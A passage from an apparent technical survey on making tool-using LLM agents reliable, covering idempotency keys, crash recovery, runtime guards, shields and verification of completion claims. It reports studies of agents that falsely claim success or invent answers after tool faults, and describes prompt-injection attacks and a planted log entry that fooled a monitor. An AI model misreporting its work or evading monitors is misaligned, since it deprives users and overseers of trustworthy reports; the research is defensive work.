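Agents escalate less when they are told that software will check their writes. One of Li's guards sent the model a message that it would verify every write before allowing an identical retry. With this guard, GPT-6 Sol escalated in 3% of late-commit runs instead of 12%, and its duplicate rate rose from 50% to 71%. The check didn't work because it couldn't detect requests in flight, but the model relied on it and became less cautious. A guard should probably report that the outcome is unknown without implying that it can determine it.

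Zhu and colleagues recommend that a handoff list the requests sent, the known effects, the possibilities still open, the remaining work and the actions still permitted. For a refund, the handoff would include the request's key, what the list showed and when, and a warning that the first request may still be in progress. Without the warning, the employee may read an empty list and make the same mistake as the agent.

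### Deciding whether to retry

Liu, Liu and Lu (2026), in *RetryBench*, give an exact rule for when a retry is justified. Let W be the set of situations that fit what the agent has seen and what the service guarantees. Then

retry justified = (valid key) or (for every w in W, the original request has ended in w and has had no effect)

An idempotency key is valid if it belongs to the same operation with the same contents and the service still stores it. The other condition is that a retry must be safe in every state of the belief set.

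This rule distinguishes good decisions from lucky ones. In RetryBench, a tool call times out, and a query that may be stale finds no trace of the request. Retrying without the original key works if the original request failed, but creates a duplicate if that request is still running or has finished but isn't visible yet. A benchmark that scored only the outcome would sometimes reward that retry.

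In the experiments, models faced 1,728 such decisions across four software tasks. In one study, the prompt explained how keys work, gave the original key and, in some versions, included an extra key that offered no protection. GPT-5.6 Luna used the right key in 39 of 40 decisions when the extra key was labeled "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when it was labeled "Candidate recovery key". In the other 30, it used the wrong key 11 times and left the decision unresolved 19 times. With labels similar to these two, it used the right key in 113 of 120 and 27 of 120 decisions, respectively. Two other GPT-5.6 models chose correctly every time.

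In another study, GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.4 chose to retry 17 to 27 percentage points less often when "retry" came first in the list of options. These tests are narrow, since researchers chose the wording and each run involved one decision. But they suggest that a program should select the key and apply the rule, because neither job needs a language model.

Zhu and colleagues tested a planner that recommends the next recovery step, such as querying, waiting or resending. Two small open models handled 58 matched cases with and without its advice. A program blocked unsafe actions in both conditions, so the comparison mainly measures whether the agents finished the task. They reached a provably safe completion in 30 cases with the advice and 9 without it. In a separate test without language models, fixed rules completed as many cases as the planner, 28 of 37, so it is unclear whether the planner's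 elaborate search adds anything beyond telling the model which step to take.

### Recovering after a crash

If the agent crashes just after sending a refund request, it may restart without knowing that it sent the request or which key it used.

*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) recommends writing each call with side effects to a permanent log before the tool runs. After a restart, the harness reports uncertain outcomes to the model. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores an agent by returning the logged result of each earlier call instead of running the tool again. This works for finished calls, but a call that was under way when the agent crashed has no logged result to return.

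Databases have long logged changes before making them. *LogAct* (2026) explains why database recovery methods don't transfer directly to agents. Many of these methods replay a fixed program, whereas a language model generates each step as it goes and may produce a different one the second time. After a crash, it might write a slightly different refund request with a new key. The log must therefore contain the exact request and its key, so the harness can resend them without calling the model.

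An agent can prevent a duplicate action without knowing what happened to the original. Xu (2026) tested this difference in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* by injecting ten classes of fault, including crashes at chosen moments, into a program that carries out agents' tool calls. The full version of the program keeps a ledger of actions, sends fixed keys and, after a restart, queries the target service to find out what happened, a step Xu calls reconciliation.

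In 200 tests with a crash or a repeated request, the full version never repeated an effect, while each of three simpler versions did so in 117. Xu then removed only the reconciliation step. The program still never repeated an effect, but in all 100 tests where the crash came after the effect, it couldn't determine whether the action had happened. Without that step, the refund agent would satisfy G(n ≤ 1) but couldn't safely report "done".

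In another test, removing the ledger and related features left all 170 effects without a record of completion. Successful recoveries fell from 300 of 300 to 200 of 300. Because this version lacked four features at once, the test can't show which matters most.

The full version handled about one-seventh as many operations per second as the simplest one. It also did not mark an action complete without saved evidence, so 75 of 100 actions stayed unresolved when Xu made the saving fail. The study is a single-author preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and its thousands of trials reuse 24 constructed cases on a target service that Xu controlled. The exact rates may not carry over to other systems, but the mechanism should, because a key alone stores nothing on the agent's side about how a call ended.

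### A repair for each fault

The table gives a sufficient repair for each fault and the assumption that a proof would still need. An agent that can't tell which fault occurred needs a repair that covers all the possibilities. After a timeout on a single refund, the agent can use the same key on every request or, if the service publishes a limit on delays, wait before the read-back.

| Fault | Sufficient repair | Remaining assumption |
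|---|---|---|
| Request lost | Resend with the same key | The service still remembers the key, and a request eventually gets through. |
| Response lost | Read-back, or resend with the same key | The list is up to date, or the service still remembers the key. |
| Late commit, limit known | Wait out the limit and the list's lag, then read | Both limits hold. |
| Late commit, no known limit | The same key on every request, including the original | The service remembers the key for longer than any request can be late. |
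| Partial execution | Resend only the missing items, or resend the batch under its original key | No missing item is still in flight, or the service resumes the batch where it stopped. |
| Double delivery | A key on the original request | The service recognises both copies even if they arrive at the same moment. |
| Stale read | Wait out the lag and read again | The lag has a known limit. |
| Success without action | Read-back after a success, then report or repair the missing effect | The query is up to date and tests the effect itself. |
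| Crash of the agent's program | Log the request and its key before sending, then reconcile or resend with that key | The log survives, and the service can report the outcome or still remembers the key. |

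## Enforcing the checked rules on a running language model

A proof that resending with the same key never pays a customer twice applies only to agents that reuse the key. A language model instructed to do this in its prompt will usually comply, but the proof doesn't guarantee this, and a customer may try to persuade it not to. In one test by Kamath and colleagues, a simulated customer who had paid for an order by credit card demanded a refund to her PayPal account. The agent's instructions allowed refunds only to the original payment method or an existing gift card, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to send the money to PayPal. It followed the rules in only four of 17 shop tasks designed to provoke such violations.

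A guard closes this gap because every tool call has to pass through it. It works in three steps:

1. It intercepts the call that the language model proposes.
2. It compares the call with its monitor state, a running summary of what has happened so far, and then allows the call, blocks it or replaces it with another.
3. When the tool responds, it updates the monitor state and passes the response on.

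The designer can verify the guard and the payment service together without modelling the language model, as long as the agent has no other route to the service.

### A guard for the refund agent

The refund guard's monitor state consists of the belief set B and the keys on the refund calls it has already let through.

| Proposed action | The guard allows it if |
|---|---|
| Refund call without a key | n + p = 0 in every state of B |
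| Refund call with a key | n + p = 0 in every state of B, or every earlier refund call for this invoice carried the same key |
| Report "done" | n = 1 and p = 0 in every state of B |
| Read-back or escalation | Always |

If a request without a key times out, the refund may already be booked or still be in flight. The guard therefore blocks a second call without a key and keeps blocking it after every empty read-back. If a read-back returns 1, the agent may report "done".

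The guard also blocks a retry that has a key if the original request had none, because the service can't identify the two as copies. This doesn't happen if the guard attaches the key itself.

If the model of the service is right, B always contains the true state, so n + p is 0 whenever the guard allows a call without a key. That call raises n + p to at most 1. Repeats with the same key add nothing. G(n ≤ 1) therefore holds whatever the language model proposes. An agent may send two refund calls in parallel, so the guard's implementation has to handle them one at a time or treat an unanswered call as possibly in flight.

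Blocking can enforce only safety properties. No guard can bring about F(n ≥ 1) by refusing calls.

### What a monitor can conclude from a partial record

A guard has to decide during the run, with some of the facts hidden. Bollig's monitor returns "true" if the property holds for every continuation of every run that fits the observations so far, "false" if it holds for none of them, and "?" otherwise.

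A "?" can mean either that a later observation could settle the answer or that no later observation can. A designer should keep these two cases apart. The table shows both for an agent with no guard and no keys, and it counts only refunds from the agent's own calls.

| What the agent has done and seen | F(n ≥ 1) | G(n ≤ 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Refund, "ok"; still running | True | Not yet known |
| Refund, timeout; still running | Not yet known | Not yet known |
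| Refund, timeout; read-back, 0; escalates and stops | Never knowable | True |
| Refund, timeout; refund, "ok"; read-back, 2 | True | False |
| Refund, timeout; refund, "ok"; read-back, 1; stops | True | Never knowable |

In the top row, the agent might still request another refund. In the bottom row, the first request may still be pending, and the agent has stopped checking. Someone with the service's ledger could settle the cases that can never be settled from the agent's record.

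A guard's response to a "?" should depend on the source of the doubt. If the doubt concerns the agent's future calls, the guard can allow the present call because it will check the later ones too. If the doubt concerns the hidden state, the guard has to block the present call because that call may cause the damage.

### Three systems that check each call

The simplest of the three looks only at the proposed call and the current data. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, studied tools that accept calls the company's policy forbids. For example, an airline's cancellation tool may cancel any reservation that exists, even if the fare doesn't allow it. The tool's response is accurate, but it doesn't report the policy breach. In their tests on the airline tasks of τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark, 78% of GPT-4o mini's failures left the database wrong without any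 error message.

The remedy is a set of gates, short functions that read the tool's name, the arguments and the database, then either allow the call or reject it with a reason. Four gates raised the success rate from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a repeat with new random seeds gave almost the same gain. The share of tasks that succeeded in all five runs rose from 8% to 26%. The gates helped most where customers lied. In one task, the customer lies about the booking to get a forbidden cancellation. The agents succeeded in 16 of 16 runs with gates and in at most 1 of 16 without, because the gate checks the booking in the database rather than relying on the customer's account.

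GPT-5.2 also improved, from 61.2% to 71.6%, though Reddy and colleagues call this result suggestive because they did not repeat it.

Fixed rules can still block calls that should be allowed. The cancellation gate blocked 161 calls, all correctly, but only two of the baggage gate's 42 blocks were correct. In a shop whose tools already rejected forbidden calls, adding gates didn't help (37 successes in 64 runs, against 40 without them). The gates also let a call through if their code crashes. That is a sensible default for an experiment, but a refund guard should block the call instead.

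Agent-C, built by Kamath and colleagues, also supports rules that require one call to come before or after another, or that refer to earlier responses or the current state of a tool. One rule lets the agent open an order only after it has looked up the user who owns it. For each proposed call, the logic solver Z3 checks whether any continuation of the run could still satisfy all the rules. If none could, Agent-C discards the call and has the language model generate another.

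With an open model, Agent-C can go back to the start of the tool's name and generate from there. Commercial models don't expose the probabilities this needs, so Agent-C has to send the whole prompt again. Qwen3-8B completed 42.1% of shop tasks with the first method and 36.5% with the second.

Kamath and colleagues prove that if the record satisfies the rules before a call, it still satisfies them after any call that Agent-C allows. Compliance was therefore 100% in every test. The share of tasks completed within the rules is more informative because no theorem guarantees it.

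| Agent | Shop tasks, unguarded | Shop tasks, Agent-C | Airline tasks, unguarded | Airline tasks, Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76.5% | 80.5% | 42.0% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5 | 71.0% | 73.6% | 38.0% | 42.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 25.5% | 53.3% | 17.3% | 35.8% |

The weakest model gained by far the most. The checks also increased Qwen3-32B's average time per task from 333 to 480 seconds.

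Unlike the gates and Agent-C, the guard in *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) tells the agent what to do next. Language models first translate a written manual into temporal formulas and conditions on arguments. A program then turns the formulas into a game on a finite graph, in which the agent picks a call and the environment picks its outcome. At each position, it marks the tools that would break a rule immediately or make a later violation unavoidable, and the tools that would advance an unfinished duty.

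In the paper's example, a manual for business trips requires checking the distance before booking anything and forbids flights shorter than 500 km. If the agent tries to book a train before checking the distance, MENTOR blocks the call, quotes the rule and suggests the check. If the agent tries to finish without a booking, MENTOR blocks that too. It can give its advice as text or act directly on the language model's output, ruling out words that lead to forbidden calls and making words that lead to useful ones more likely.

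Anand and colleagues measure the probability that all five runs of a task succeed. When the model received advice as text, this probability rose from 34% to 61% for GPT-5.4 mini on airline tasks, and from 21% to 40% on shop tasks. Claude Haiku 4.5 gained less, from 55% to 64% and from 23% to 26%. Llama 3.1, a much weaker model, went from 0% to 76% on a set of banking tasks. On another benchmark, Llama sometimes failed to follow the advice, and intervening directly on its output worked better, raising its score from roughly 5–20% to 30–60%.

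### What these guards assume about the tools

All three systems check a tool call before it runs, but none checks afterwards whether the call had its intended effect. The table shows what their rules can refer to and the conditions the tools must meet for the rules to work.

| System | Rules refer to | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Gates | The proposed call and the effects already in the database | The database is up to date, and nothing is on its way to it |
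| Agent-C | Calls, earlier responses, and effects visible in the tool's current state | Responses are accurate, and no other process changes the state |
| MENTOR | Calls and the outcomes that tools report | A reported success is a real one, and a real success gets reported |

Kamath and colleagues explicitly state the assumption about other processes, which rules out late commits. If the designer of the refund agent writes the natural rule, "allow a refund only if the invoice has none", then in state (0, 1) a gate or Agent-C would look up the refunds, find none and allow the second call. A limit on refund calls, which Agent-C's language can express, avoids this problem.

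MENTOR could itself push the agent towards the double payment. In the travel example, the duty to book ends only when a booking call reports success. A refund duty written the same way would stay open after a lost response, even though the customer already has the money. MENTOR would then remind the agent of the duty and suggest another refund call. If MENTOR acts on the model's output, it pushes harder towards that call with every step the agent delays. To prevent this, the designer needs a rule against repeating the call without a key, and a refund duty that a read-back can also fulfil.

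Adding one of these systems to the refund agent therefore wouldn't by itself enforce G(n ≤ 1). This isn't a flaw in the systems, which are meant to stop violations of company policy.

### When the record itself is wrong

A guard also depends on its own record of events. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) tested how much. Without running any agents, they fed recorded runs from two security benchmarks to MonPoly, a program that checks event logs against temporal rules. In one benchmark, AgentDojo, attackers plant instructions in the emails and web pages that an agent reads. In the other, STAC, a series of harmless-looking calls leads up to a harmful one.

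Five general rules required approval before risky actions such as deleting, paying or sending data out. They flagged 70.1% of the 1,931 successful attacks on GPT-4o in AgentDojo and 71.8% of the 483 attacks in STAC. They also flagged 29.3% of 123 harmless runs, which is far too many for a guard that blocks whatever it flags.

Most of these false alarms occur because the AgentDojo benchmark limits the user to a single message, with no chance to approve anything, so the rule "no payment without approval" flags every payment. Another rule flagged a transfer only if the payee had never appeared as a sender or recipient in earlier account data. On banking tasks, this rule reduced false alarms from 44% to 24% of harmless runs, but detection also fell, from 79.2% to 70.0%.

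#### Mislabelled events

MonPoly can apply a rule about payments only if the calls that make payments are labelled as such. Kekatos and colleagues labelled tools using keywords in the tools' names, and the results matched their own labels for 47 of 54 tools. Across four ways of labelling, detection in AgentDojo ranged from 69.0% to 79.9% and false alarms from 26.0% to 43.9%.

At first, the letters "ack" counted as a sign of approval, but they also occur in the names of tools for the messaging service Slack. Correcting this error and a similar one with read-only tools raised detection from 61.6% to 70.1%.

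For the refund guard, the worst mislabelling would be to miss a tool that can pay customers but has a name such as "adjust_balance". The guard would let that tool's calls through without updating the belief set. It is safer to list every permitted tool by hand and block the rest.

#### Falsified origins

The rule about known payees has a weakness, because an attacker can write into the record it relies on. Kekatos and colleagues added a line to each flagged run that was formatted like an account entry and named the attacker as an earlier payee. MonPoly then stopped flagging 94% of the 403 flagged banking runs. When they did the same with email addresses, it stopped flagging 99% of 203 flagged runs on office tasks. Naming the attacker in ordinary prose had no effect.

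The fix accepts a payee as known only if a lookup the agent itself made returned the name. With this change, the planted line cleared none of the runs, and detection and false alarms did not change. The two versions of the rule behave identically on records without an attack, so only a test with an attacker reveals the difference. The fix doesn't help if the attacker controls the tool that answers the lookup.

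A customer could try the same thing on the refund agent by sending an email that looks like an empty list of refunds. Suppose the service books late requests within 60 seconds or not at all, and the guard updates its belief set from any text that looks like a read-back. After 60 seconds, the forged list would reduce the set to (0, 0), and the guard would allow a second refund. The guard should accept a read-back only as the direct response to a query that the guard itself forwarded.

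That guard also needs a clock to enforce rules with time limits. None of the benchmark records contains timestamps, so Kekatos and colleagues had to write their own logs to test such rules. In one log, MonPoly allowed a data export 12 hours after the user had consented and flagged the same export after 48 hours.

### Shields that a program computes

A person who understood the payment service wrote the refund guard's rules. For a larger system, a program can compute the rules, and the result is called a shield. *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability* (Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu, 2025) constructs shields for POMDPs.

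Their shield takes the current belief set and returns the actions the agent may choose from. It permits an action only if, whatever the true state and whatever happens next, the agent ends up with a belief set from which some policy can still keep it safe. Computing these actions requires a list of possible steps but not their probabilities.

The refund guard is a shield of this kind, with "two refunds" as the outcome to avoid. Carr and colleagues also consider shields that ensure some policy can still reach a goal with probability 1. If the goal is a refund, such a shield would block even the first call if it had no key, because a timeout could leave the agent unable to retry safely. The hand-written guard allows that call. The shield would allow only calls with keys, and it would not limit how many steps success may take.

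The number of belief sets can again grow exponentially with the number of states, and computing a shield is EXPTIME-complete. One test problem was a maze in which the agent can't see its own position and sometimes moves two squares instead of one. Computing the shield took about ten minutes for a maze with 101 states and an hour and three-quarters for one with 257. It ran out of time for a maze with 401 states.

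Carr and colleagues therefore divide the system into parts, compute a shield for each, and let the agent do only what every part's shield allows. They prove that the combination is safe if the parts together cover all the states. Computing the shields for the 401-state maze this way took 27 minutes.

The refund agent can use the same idea when it handles several invoices. If it sends one refund request per invoice, each invoice has three possible belief sets, so ten invoices have 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations. If the invoices don't affect one another, a guard can keep a separate set for each invoice and doesn't need to handle the combinations.

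The guarantee depends on which possible steps the model includes. For example, a shield computed from a model that omits late commits would allow a second refund call after an empty read-back.

### What blocking costs

Dantas and colleagues conclude in their survey that blocking unsafe actions does not necessarily lead to safely completed tasks. Tests of individual guards support this. In one airline task, the agent kept proposing the same forbidden change, a gate kept rejecting it, and all five runs failed. Anand and colleagues saw agents under competing guards repeatedly retry blocked calls.

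A guard can make the agent less useful. Kamath and colleagues tested DynaGuard, which uses a second language model to judge each call. With Qwen3-32B on shop tasks, compliance rose from 38% to 77%, but the share of tasks completed within the rules fell from 25.5% to 9.6%.

A guard can tell the agent why it blocked a call. The gates do this, and Reddy and colleagues note that part of the improvement from the gates may come from the explanation rather than the block. If Agent-C can't find a permitted call within a set number of attempts, it also records an error for the language model to read. Explanations work less well with weak models, as the results with Llama 3.1 showed.

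Another reply is to offer a safe alternative. MENTOR suggests a specific call, and the refund guard can add a key to the first request if the service accepts keys.

If there is no safe alternative, the guard needs a way to hand the case to a person. The customer who wanted her refund on PayPal was passed to a human agent after Agent-C blocked the transfer. The refund agent needs this option too, because if a request without a key is lost, the guard blocks both another refund call and a report of "done" for the rest of the run. MENTOR avoids an endless run by letting the agent finish after a set number of calls. For refunds, escalating after a few empty read-backs would be better.

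At the failure rates in the earlier example, 90% of refunds without keys succeed at once, and a read-back confirms another 5%. The guard sends the remaining 5% to a person, or 50,000 cases in a million refunds, and in one in five of those cases the first request is still in flight. With a key on every request and one retry, the agent needs help only if neither request was booked by the time it reads the list. If the two failures are independent, that happens in 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of cases, or 2,500 in a million. Both guards prevent double payments, but the one without keys sends twenty times as many cases to a person.

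## Checking the agent's claim that the task is done

A guard that checks only tool calls can prevent a double payment, but it can't stop the agent from telling a customer that a refund has gone through when it hasn't. A false report also causes harm, because the case is then closed and nobody looks at it again.

False reports of completion are common. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, examined 9,876 customer-service runs from τ²-bench. In 36% of the 1,730 failed runs, the agent's closing message reported an action that had not taken place. The share was 45% for airline tasks and 47% for retail tasks, but only 3% for telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result independently. In Li's Limbo tests, about 90% of the runs with duplicates ended in a false report of completion.

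### Why a true report requires knowledge

Reporting "done" is one of the agent's actions, and G(done → n = 1) requires that n be 1 whenever the agent takes it. Suppose the agent reports "done" while its belief set contains a state in which n is not 1. By the definition of a belief set, some run with the same observations ends in that state. The agent's policy depends only on its observations, so it reports "done" in that run too, and the report is false. To satisfy the requirement, the agent must therefore report "done" only when n is 1 in every state of its belief set, that is, when it knows that n = 1.

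The refund guard also required p = 0 before a report, but this follows from the condition on n. A belief set includes every state that silent steps can reach, so a set that contains (1, 1) also contains (2, 0). Therefore, if n is 1 in every state in the set, no request can still be in flight.

*Relating Knowledge and Coordinated Action* (Moses, 2016) proves a general version, the knowledge of preconditions principle. If a fact is a necessary condition for an agent's action, so is the agent's knowledge of that fact. One of the paper's examples is a cash machine that may pay only customers with enough money in their accounts. Alice has enough, but the machine has lost its connection to the bank, so it has to refuse her. The bank's rule mentions only her balance, but no machine can follow the rule without information about that balance.

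Moses writes Kφ for "the agent knows φ". Kφ holds if φ is true at every moment, in every run, when the agent's local state is the same as it is now. The local state is the information the agent can use to choose an action. Moses's proof has the same steps as the refund argument.

Even an object without a mind can have knowledge in this sense. Moses gives the example of a lamp switch, which in the "off" position knows that the lamp isn't lit. In the "on" position, it knows that the lamp is lit, but only if no possible run contains a burnt-out bulb. An agent's knowledge therefore depends on the failure assumption, so a guaranteed 60-second limit on late requests lets the refund agent learn that its request got lost.

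The theorem assumes that the local state determines whether the agent acts. A language model that picks its words at random may break this assumption by reporting "done" after one log and continuing to work after an identical one. The conclusion still holds, because a "done" report must be true in every run. If the model has any chance of reporting "done" after a log that is consistent with an unfinished task, and its random choices don't depend on the hidden state, then in some run it reports "done" when the task is unfinished.

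*Explainability Requirements as Hyperproperties* (2025) describes KLTL, which adds the knowledge operator K to linear temporal logic. In KLTL, the refund agent has to satisfy G(done → K(n = 1)). The paper defines K by comparing only runs of the same length, which assumes the agent can count every step. The refund agent can't count late commits, so its K has to cover all runs with the same observations, even if their lengths differ.

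*Epistemic-Probabilistic Model for Guarded Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (2026) defines a guard this way. The language model proposes an action, and a program permits it only if a stated knowledge condition holds. The formal results cover agents that exchange information in pairs, and they explicitly exclude arbitrary records of tool calls. The refund agent's belief set is small enough for a program to evaluate K by checking each state.

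### Done, not done and unknown

Success here means that exactly one refund has been made and nothing is still in flight. This can be true in every state of the belief set, in none, or in only some, and the truthful report for the agent to give is different in each case.

| Belief set | Truthful report |
|---|---|
| (1, 0) | Done |
| (0, 0) | Not done: no refund |
| (2, 0) | Not done: two refunds |
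| (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) | Unknown: perhaps one refund |
| (1, 0), (1, 1), (2, 0) | Unknown: at least one refund, perhaps two |

An agent without keys or a time limit can never truthfully report that a refund failed after its only request timed out, because it can't know that the request got lost. "I was unable to process the refund" has no better basis than "done", though it sounds more modest. It may do more harm than "done" if an employee reads it and pays the customer by hand while the first request is still pending.

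An agent that can report only "success" or "failure" has to guess when it doesn't know which occurred. Graders should also count false claims of success and false claims of failure separately. *CodeActionBench* (2026), which tests agents that control robots by writing code, does this and puts attempts that end without a claim in a third category. In their failed attempts, its three agents claimed success 15%, 34% and 27% of the time, correctly reported failure 70%, 37% and 29% of the time, and otherwise made no claim. Counting only false successes would make the third agent look better than the second, even though it reported failure less often.

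Some agents also falsely claim success when their log already contains evidence of the failure, and better read-backs won't help an agent that doesn't use what it reads. In *RUIBench* (2026), another robot benchmark, the coding agents Claude Code and Codex ended 82% and 71% of their failed episodes with a claim of completion. A separate judge that saw only the final images these agents had received recognised 70% of Claude Code's false claims and 81% of Codex's.

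### Invented answers after a tool fault

*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) studies what agents report when a tool fails. Its test bed, RetryRealistic, gives an agent eight tools that work on real files, databases and a local web server. It injects nine types of fault into 30 tasks, each with a known answer and an alternative route to it. Four language models completed 2,100 runs with a planned fault.

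| Language model | Invented answer | Correct answer | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 5.5% | 67.6% | 26.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 18.7% | 33.0% | 48.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.0% | 62.9% | 18.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.9% | 18.9% | 55.2% |
| All four | 17.3% | 45.6% | 37.1% |

Claude Haiku was nearly as accurate as DeepSeek but invented answers more than three times as often. The type of fault mattered even more than the language model. When a tool returned only part of the data, 38.3% of runs ended in an invented answer. When the operating system denied access to a file, 15.3% of runs ended in an invented answer and 78.1% in an honest failure.

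In one run, a read returned half the rows of a table, and the agent reported a total revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750. The agent correctly added up the rows it received, so "fabrication" is a harsh word for this, but the user still gets a wrong figure stated as fact.

Kaynar and colleagues changed only what the faulty call returned, to separate the effect of the response's content from that of the fault type. The agent invented answers in 35.2% of runs when the call returned misleading partial data, in 19.8% when it returned a valid but empty result, and in 16.0% when it returned an explicit denial. They call the mechanism silent ingestion, meaning that the agent accepts damaged data when it first receives it and builds an answer on it. In 554 of the 609 runs in which a tool returned partial or corrupted data, the agent repeated the call at most once.

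Repeating the call may not have helped, because these faults were persistent and a second call returned damaged data again. An agent that suspects a truncated table needs a different observation, such as a count of the rows. The refund agent has the same problem, since it learns nothing from reading an empty list repeatedly.

Telling agents never to invent values helped only where they could see that something was wrong. The instruction reduced invented answers from 17.3% to 13.7% overall, but with partial data the rate went from 38% to 40%. Removing the agents' step-by-step reasoning raised the overall rate to 25.6%, perhaps because they then had no chance to notice that a result looked incomplete.

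### Why a language-model judge is not enough

In an early version of their monitor, Kaynar and colleagues asked a second language model whether the agent's final answer was invented. That model was judging correctness without any way to verify it. Of its 118 vetoes, 46 rejected wrong answers and 39 rejected correct ones.

Advani tested five judge models with five kinds of prompt, and also gave judges the full task specification. None scored above 0.65 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation of false successes from real ones. The judges gave higher completion scores to runs that ended in confident language, whether or not the action had succeeded. A simple classifier based on word frequencies reached 0.83 on new tasks, so it is useful for choosing runs to review. But it can't distinguish a lost request from a late one, and neither can any other method that uses only the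 log.

The later monitor does most of its final check in ordinary code:

1. It extracts the main values in the answer and vetoes the answer if none of them appears in any tool output.
2. If the answer contains no value to check, it asks the agent to restate the result and checks again.
3. If the task asks for a sum, an average or a count, it recalculates the figure from the rows the agent retrieved and vetoes a mismatch. This happens before any veto under the first check, because a correct total need not appear in any tool output.
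4. A language model then checks only whether the answer addresses the question that the user asked.

After a veto, the agent may revise its answer once, so a mistaken veto doesn't necessarily lose a correct answer. With the monitor, invented answers fell from 17.3% to 10.8% and correct ones rose from 45.6% to 56.3%. The improvement can't all be attributed to the final check, because the monitor also advises the agent during the run once an error has appeared. Claude Haiku gave fewer invented answers with the monitor, but also fewer correct ones.

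A check against tool outputs can't detect an output that is itself wrong. When the agent received only partial data, the rate of invented answers fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%. A truncated read produces no error, and the monitor never acted in 224 of 324 such runs. Recalculating wouldn't have caught the false revenue figure either, because $32,000 is the correct sum of the rows the agent received.

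### Measuring before claiming

Rodrigues, Rodrigues and Reddy G (2026), in *Done Is Not Correct*, had agents design mechanical parts by writing code for a computer-aided design program. The program can measure the finished part exactly, so a grader can check every claim against the part itself. Each of four language models attempted 13 tasks three times, giving 156 attempts per arrangement.

In the single-shot arrangement, the agent wrote its code once and saw no measurements. In the other arrangement, the harness ran the code and returned the part's dimensions, volume and holes, but not the target values or a verdict. If the agent reported "done" along with new code, the harness did not accept the report until the agent had seen the measurements of that code.

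| Outcome of claimed attempts | Single-shot | Measurement before claim |
|---|---|---|
| Correct part | 98 | 121 |
| Valid solid, but wrong | 22 | 5 |
| No valid solid | 33 | 0 |
| All claims | 153 | 126 |

The 22 parts that were valid but wrong are the silent failures, because nothing about them signals an error. Measuring the parts before claiming the task was done cut these failures to 5 and raised the share of correct claims from 64% to 96%.

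A third arrangement gave the same feedback but let the agent claim it was done even when its code had not been measured. It produced 14 silent failures, and only 68% of its claims were correct. Rodrigues and colleagues therefore partly retracted their interpretation of their pilot study. They now attribute the improvement to the rule about when the agent may claim completion rather than to the repeated feedback itself. The difference between 14 and 5 silent failures could be chance (p = 0.056), but the difference in the share of correct claims is far too large to be chance. However, for two of the four models, the runs without the rule took place three months after the runs with it.

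The first grader was too lenient. A stricter version changed 18 of 519 verdicts from pass to fail and none from fail to pass, which exposed 17 silent failures. One task, an L-shaped bracket, had an ambiguous description and accounted for many of the failures. With that task excluded, the single-shot agents still had 16 silent failures, compared with 2 under the measurement rule.

Requiring a measurement doesn't ensure that the agent acts on it. In one attempt, a hole should have run through the full 30 mm of a part but stopped after 15 mm. The agent noted that the hole was half the required length but still reported "done", with a stated confidence of 0.60. RECEIPT likewise reduced false successes but did not eliminate them.

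The part also doesn't change after it is measured, but a refund can arrive after the agent has read the list. The same rule would therefore help the refund agent less.

### Programs that decide when an agent may stop

Some harnesses take the decision to stop away from the language model. Goal-Autopilot, which Deng (2026), in *Goal-Autopilot*, presents, has a language model turn the task into steps, each with an executable check. The run can end in "done" only after every check has passed, and otherwise it stalls. Deng proves that "done" then implies that the agent has reached the goal, under three assumptions:

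- A check passes only if its condition is true.
- No route to "done" avoids the checks.
- The conditions together imply the goal.

The last assumption is the hardest to secure, because a language model writes the plan. In one early test, the task required a file named hello.py, but the plan checked for hellopy.py. In the main experiment, 10 of 1,050 runs (0.95%) ended in a false success, compared with 25% for a rival system that organises the agent's work into states but has no such checks. The paper's abstract calls false success "structurally impossible", which is true only if the assumptions hold.

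An up-to-date list showing one refund is enough to confirm the refund agent's claim if the agent has sent only one request, but not if it has sent two without a key. The program that approves the agent's report therefore needs the earlier calls as well as the latest reading, and a belief set combines the two.

In *When May an Agent Stop?*, Liu (2026) requires the agent to submit a certificate that links each claim in its answer to a recorded tool response and a permitted calculation. A program checks that each response exists, indicates success and concerns the right subject and dates, then repeats the calculation. This could catch a refund agent that cites another customer's refund, which can happen when a service ignores a misnamed filter.

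In tests with planted faults, the certificate check allowed none of 288 unsafe completions, while the existing program Liu compared it with allowed 252. He acknowledges that the planted faults match what the certificate checks, which favours his method. In another test, with live agents, none of 66 runs that started with incomplete evidence stopped too early, compared with 40 of 66 under a controller built around the comparison program. The number of tasks the agents completed with proper support stayed about the same. The certificate shows only that the record supports the answer, so the check would allow a refund report based on a false "ok".

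A checker can also get evidence directly from the tools or the database. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) describes a verifier that, for some tools, repeats the read-only call an agent cites and uses the new response. This catches an agent that misquotes a response, but a service that ignored a filter the first time will probably ignore it again. *Veritas* (2026) generates verifiers that compare the database before and after a run. If the database can show whether the agent met a requirement, the verifier must go by the database, even if the conversation suggests otherwise. Without this rule, one generated verifier accepted a date of birth mentioned in the conversation in place of a recorded identity check.

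*StateAct* (Yang, Jian and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate agent to check the first agent's work. The checking agent receives the task and access to the computer, but not the first agent's account of what it did. In one case, it found that the calendar contained only 8 of the 14 events the first agent should have imported. Over 108 tasks, it rejected nine results, eight of them correctly, but it passed 68 of the 76 imperfect results that reached it.

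Most of those 68 contained wrong values or mistakes in reasoning. The checker was good at detecting a missing or unsaved file, but when it worked out a value again from the same source and with the same interpretation as the agent, it got the same wrong answer. These failures coincide, as they do when one redaction tool is run twice on the same file. A refund checker that reads the same outdated list as the agent will also give the same answer. The payment service's ledger is better evidence, but it covers only the refunds booked by the time someone reads it.
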